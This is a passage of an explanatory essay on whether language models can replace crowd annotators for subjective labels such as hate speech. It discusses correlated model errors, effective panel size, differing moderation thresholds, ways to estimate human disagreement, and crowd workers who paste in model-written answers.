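Even a second panel of people would not have matched the first perfectly. The Spearman-Brown formula, applied to the agreement between pairs of workers, predicts that two panels of three would agree at about 0.69 on conspiracy, 0.59 on hate speech and 0.36 on satire. The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes, but it suggests that much of the models' poor score on satire comes from the workers' inconsistency.

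Testing a replacement for the crowd against the crowd's own majority is also circular. Suppose the majority is wrong about 15 of 100 comments. A model that repeats all 15 mistakes and makes no others scores 100%. A better model that gets those 15 right but makes five mistakes elsewhere scores 80%, although it is right about 95 comments.

In the election data, single models agreed with the workers' majority on hate speech at an average kappa of 0.38. If each model had reproduced that majority with independent errors, two models would have agreed with each other at roughly 0.38 × 0.38, or 0.15. They agreed at 0.62, so the models' labels have something in common that the workers' majority lacks. The models may share a mistake, or they may all correctly label hate speech that the workers missed. More comparisons with the same workers could not settle which.

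*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for other subjective labels. GPT-4's labels matched those of a Llama model (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's labels matched the human majority (0.47 and 0.44). When annotators reviewed a model's suggestions, models scored significantly higher against the resulting labels. A benchmark built this way partly tests models against a model's own suggestions.

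### Strong consensus as a sign of reliability

For projects with no human benchmark, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) propose taking the majority vote of ten to fifteen models and using the models' agreement to judge how far to trust the result. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, they tested eleven models on 1,000 items from each of four standard datasets, none of which concerned hate speech.

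| Task | Alpha among the models | F1 of the majority | F1 of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 0.90 | 0.874 | 0.913 |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.91 | 0.952 | 0.961 |
| Type of thing an encyclopedia entry describes | 0.93 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Purpose of a citation in a scientific paper | 0.68 | 0.791 | 0.819 |

de-Marcos and colleagues say explicitly that agreement does not imply validity, but they regard an alpha above 0.8 as strong evidence that the labels can stand in for the truth. The models did agree least on the task where their majority was least accurate. But they agreed almost equally well about news topics and film reviews, and their majority was wrong about 13% of the news stories and only around 5% of the reviews. Some of the news "errors" may be debatable, since a story about a technology company could belong under business or technology.

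The protocol also estimates each model's skill by how often it agrees with the majority. On the news stories, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate of the eleven models but ranked second from last on this measure. A Grok model ranked first but was right less often than the majority. A researcher who used these estimates to drop outliers could have dropped the most accurate model. Reliability weighting can penalise knowledgeable human annotators in the same way.

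### How many votes a panel is worth

Models learn from similar text, so they can share errors much as people with similar backgrounds do. Kohli measured this with nine models from seven developers on three language-inference datasets, again treating the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On one dataset, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these answers were wrong. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

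Two other studies allow a similar calculation. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for products in online shops. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models. The last column applies the formula for effective crowd size.

| Study | Models or configurations | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
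| Kohli | 9 | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Eleven models would be worth between 2.2 and 2.6 independent votes at the correlations Kohli found, compared with at least four for ten human labels. Using models from different developers may not help much, since the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's main test each combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

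Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Tempting wrong answers and mistakes in the answer key would also produce some of this overlap. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of better models won't necessarily be more independent.

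Pooling can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members, and the majority vote in de-Marcos and colleagues' study always came close to the best model, which a researcher could not have identified without correct labels. In other cases pooling loses accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

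None of these studies measured how strongly the models' errors correlate on hate speech. The 0.62 agreement between models on the election posts suggests that the correlation is substantial there too, but only if the workers' majority was mostly right.

### The same sentence, different scores

Models can share mistakes and still have different thresholds for hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven moderation systems. They built the hateful ones by combining 125 groups with 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. Average scores for these sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

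Differences in scale may explain part of this gap. Some systems report their confidence that a text breaks a rule, while others rate how hateful it is, so a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in both. But the order of the systems changed between target groups, and a difference in scale or strictness alone would have left it much the same.

| System | Hateful sentences about "woke people" | Hateful sentences about Christians |
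|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's moderation service gave the lowest score in the first column and the second-highest in the second. A plausible reason is that it treats religion, but not political outlook, as a protected characteristic. The systems also differed on positive sentences that contain a slur. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated the slur as harmful in any context, while other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment.

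A majority vote among these systems would therefore partly reflect company policies, and replacing one system could change the verdict for a whole target group. A project can reduce this problem by giving general-purpose models its own written rule. Fasching and Lelkes left out definitions to see how each system classified hate speech by default.

### Reproducing the spread of opinion

The share of models that label a text "hateful" is a poor substitute for the share of people who would when the goal is to measure how divided people are. Researchers have tried three other ways to estimate human disagreement.

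Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of labels and a stated error rate. The researcher takes some items that people have already labelled and scores how unlikely each human label is under the model, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it. For a 10% error rate, the cut-off is the score that about 90% of those labels fall below. For a new comment, the set contains every label that scores below the cut-off. If the new comments resemble the old ones, the set will include the human label at least 90% of the time.

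A comment whose set contains both "hateful" and "not hateful" goes to human review. However, the guarantee applies only to the kind of labels the researcher used to set the cut-off. If a crowd that misreads a dialect supplied those labels, the sets will reliably include the crowd's mistakes. The error rate is also an average, so it can be much higher for one dialect than for the rest. If 10% of comments are in that dialect and the sets include the right label for only half of them, including it for 94.4% of the other comments still gives 90% overall.

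*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) used the surprise scores, without the label sets, to compare four small models with annotators in four datasets of abusive content. The models were generally less certain where people disagreed more. But when they chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger models tended to be more confident than the smaller ones. Low uncertainty therefore does not prove that people would agree with the model.

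Lai and colleagues also report that the models consistently resembled young men from sub-Saharan Africa least, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. If the models were equally close to every group, about 25% of each group would be among the quarter of annotators most similar to a given model. The figure for these men was usually 21% to 22%, but there were only 169 of them, so chance alone would often move it by three points.

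A second approach is to train a model on the label distribution. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked two models to label posts as offensive or not and to state their confidence, and compared the result with the votes of five people per post.

| Model | Correlation with human vote shares before training | After training on vote shares |
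|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.50 | 0.72 |

This is a clear improvement, but it depended on training with votes about similar posts. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen on human disagreement about sentiment instead, its correlation on offensive posts was only 0.60. After training on disagreement about sarcasm it was 0.53, lower than with no training. The models had learned how particular annotators disagreed about one kind of text, rather than what divides people in general.

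The third approach is to tell a model to answer as, say, a Black woman or a conservative man. Lai and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models given varied identities still produced less varied answers than people do. This fits the earlier finding that few assigned characters scored high for racist beliefs. It is also to be expected because demographics predict individual ratings only weakly. A prompt that names a group therefore leaves out most of what makes its members differ.

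### Crowd workers who paste in model answers

Labels collected from crowdworkers may come from language models. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied the questions and pasted in answers. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Because the samples were small, the true rates could be about 3% to 19% on Prolific and 71% to 91% on Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were more alike than the rest.

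Other estimates fall in between. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to write text, and a later study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted doing so. They also surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed answers written by models. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed them more often, which suggests that others had missed some.

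Workers who paste in labels from a language model could make a crowd look more reliable than it is. Suppose that honest workers agree with one another, and with any model, at a kappa of 0.30, and that all workers and models use the label "hateful" equally often. If a share q of workers paste in answers from the same model, the average kappa between two workers is 0.30 + 0.70q². If they each use a different model, and the models agree with one another at 0.62, as on the election posts, the average is 0.30 + 0.32q².

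| Share of workers pasting | Kappa, same model | Kappa, different models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 8% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 34% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 84% | 0.79 | 0.53 |

At 84%, a project would nearly reach the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends, even though its honest workers agreed no better than before. Anyone comparing a model with this crowd would also mostly be comparing it with other models' output.

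All the estimates above concern written answers, and workers have less reason to consult a model when they only have to click a label. Some may click carelessly instead. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of flagged participants passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, although current models answered it easily. Careless clicking lowers agreement, whereas copying the same model would raise it, so agreement on a labelling task could rise or fall overall. Wang and colleagues recruited their workers on Mechanical Turk weeks after that survey, but screened them strictly. The workers' low agreement is some evidence that they were not all copying the same model.

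Labels that workers copy from a language model are hard to detect because a click has no writing style to analyse. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests collecting model labels for the same items and checking whether workers' answers still correlate with each other once those labels are taken into account. If they don't, the workers have probably added nothing of their own. Prevention may be easier on some platforms. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste reduced apparent model use, but 29% of participants gave useless answers.

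### Applying a rule and measuring opinion

Language models are best suited to rule-based labelling. They can apply the same written policy to a million comments without fatigue, and a project can rerun them cheaply when the policy changes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, on both easier and harder tasks. Crowd workers agreed less with the coders, though that comparison used only 20 texts.

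Models can label consistently and still misinterpret the rule, so someone who knows the policy has to check a random sample of their labels, including unanimous ones. The sample can be small. If 9% of unanimous labels were wrong, as in Kohli's main test, checking 50 of them would find at least one mistake more than 99% of the time. To check labels on coded insults and dialect, the sample needs to include enough such comments, and the checker has to understand them.

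A survey of opinion needs people because, although a model can use people's past writing or votes to predict how a population would answer, only new answers from that population can confirm the prediction. The six models that labelled the election posts were trained on text that ended between October 2023 and January 2025, but the posts ran until July 2025. If a phrase became an insult after the training text ended, or the targets of an insult began to use it proudly, all six models could have agreed on a label based on the old meaning.
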